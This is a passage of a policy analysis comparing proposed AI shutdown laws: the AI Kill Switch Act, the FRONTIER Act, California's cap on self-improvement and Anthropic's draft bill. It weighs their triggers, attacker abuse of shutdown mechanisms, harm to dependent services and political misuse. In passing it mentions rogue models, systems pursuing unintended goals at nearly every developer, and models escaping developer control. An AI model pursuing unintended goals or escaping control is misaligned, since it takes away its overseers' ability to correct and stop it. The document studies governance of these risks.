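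The AI Kill Switch Act would not let officials intervene against GPT-6 Astra because of its capabilities alone. They would have to wait until the model misbehaved or did serious damage, even though OpenAI itself had rated its cyber skills as Critical. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, that rating would be strong evidence for intervention. Because that Act's trigger is a risk, the secretary would not have to show that an attack was more likely than not. OpenAI would argue that its safeguards made the risk immaterial.

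OpenAI might also argue, as Anthropic did about Fable, that other models could do the same things. The FRONTIER Act gives this argument some support because, for weapons, it counts only help that is "not publicly available". But the bill's exclusion for public information requires a source other than a foundation model, so a developer would not qualify for it just because rival chatbots gave the same dangerous answer.

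The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to the trend at Anthropic either, unless one of the company's research systems caused an incident. The FRONTIER Act covers development and could apply in principle, but the secretary would have to identify a catastrophic risk from a particular model. METR's measurement of research speed does not establish such a risk.

### Whether California could cap self-improvement without imminence

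California's proposed cap seems designed for the trend case. Accounts of the report mention imminence as a condition for the shutdown power but not for the cap. The governor's summary describes the cap as a way "to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm", and Al Bayan reports that the state could restrict automated research if it carried catastrophic risks. Under a statute with this design, officials would have to show a catastrophic risk, but not that the harm was imminent.

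There is a reasonable case for leaving imminence out. A cap would be a standing limit, so officials could set it through ordinary rule-making, with public comment and time to test the evidence. Imminence matters more when officials want to skip those steps.

The definition of self-improvement is a bigger obstacle. The governor's summary describes it as a model designing "its own successor without human input". People still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, so under this definition the state might have nothing to cap yet. Officials could reply that the proposal covers the "development" of self-improvement as well as its use, and that research leading towards it counts as development. CalMatters describes the recommendation more broadly, as limits on using AI to design AI, which would clearly include what Anthropic does now.

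The state would also need something to measure. The report recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research. A limit on that figure would be harder to manipulate than one on the share of tasks that AI leads, but better algorithms would let a company automate more research with the same computing, and a company could move the work to data centres in another state. The text of Initiative 25-0034, *AI Worker Protection*, tried to address relocation by covering any sufficiently large company with at least 100 frontier AI staff in California.

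### A switch that attackers could use

A mechanism that can cut off every user of a model at once would attract attackers. A hostile state could disable a service that hospitals and banks rely on by triggering the mechanism, or by forging an order convincing enough for a company to obey. There is a precedent in telecommunications. American telephone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered surveillance, and in 2024 Chinese state hackers who broke into several of them copied information connected with such orders.

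The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by having Homeland Security order a shutdown while the company keeps the controls. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, the law would also give attackers little new to target, since Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos within hours in June without a mandate. The risk would grow if every company built the same mechanism from the standards that the bill tells the department to publish. California's plan to involve cloud providers would also let more people stop a model, and each of them would need protection.

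### Services that depend on the model

Businesses worry about losing a model without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about the AI Kill Switch Act within days of its introduction. Legion LegalTech claimed serious harm after it lost access to Fable overnight, and a hospital or an electricity company could suffer much more.

Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses this. When Homeland Security writes the rules, it must consider whether shutting down a system could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The trigger for these options would be "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, which is looser than the trigger for an emergency order.

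The bill requires only that an emergency order be proportionate to the incident, and does not mention the harm to customers. An order could meet that test and still do more damage than the incident. California's least-restrictive-measure rule is better in this respect, though it too compares measures by whether they remove the threat. Neither is as complete as the British proportionality test, whose last step is to weigh the harm a measure does against the good it achieves.

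### Vague triggers and political use

Broader triggers are easier for officials to use against a company they dislike. Bureau of AI warns that officials would have to interpret California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" under pressure, because both standards depend on judgement rather than measurement. The AI Kill Switch Act names more specific events, but one of them is a system pursuing an unintended goal, which has happened at nearly every developer. Homeland Security could therefore choose which developers to act against.

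*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu's reply that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, supports him by pointing to the June order. It argues that even if the order was justified, officials had to improvise with laws designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. This is a strong argument against keeping the present law but a weaker defence of a vague trigger, because Congress could grant clear authority and define the trigger precisely in the same bill.

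A new shutdown power would also protect developers only if it replaced existing powers. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves those in place, so an administration could still use export controls when they were easier. The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". But an official could still claim to be acting on other grounds, such as the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic.

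### A power that Anthropic would accept

In the autumn, Anthropic circulated a draft bill to Congress that would let the government block a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

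Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use. These rules would have prevented the June order in the form it took, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in them. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that the company told the news agency AFP the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

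Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* presented Anthropic's draft bill as lax. Nobody would have to die before the government could act, because the figure of 50 describes the size of the risk, and the FRONTIER Act and California's reporting law use the same number. The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary issue the order and defend it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's bill would make the government convince a judge first. This need not take long if officials have their evidence ready, since a federal judge can grant a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. It would take longer if the evidence were a classified test that was new to the judge and the judge had no technical adviser to explain it.
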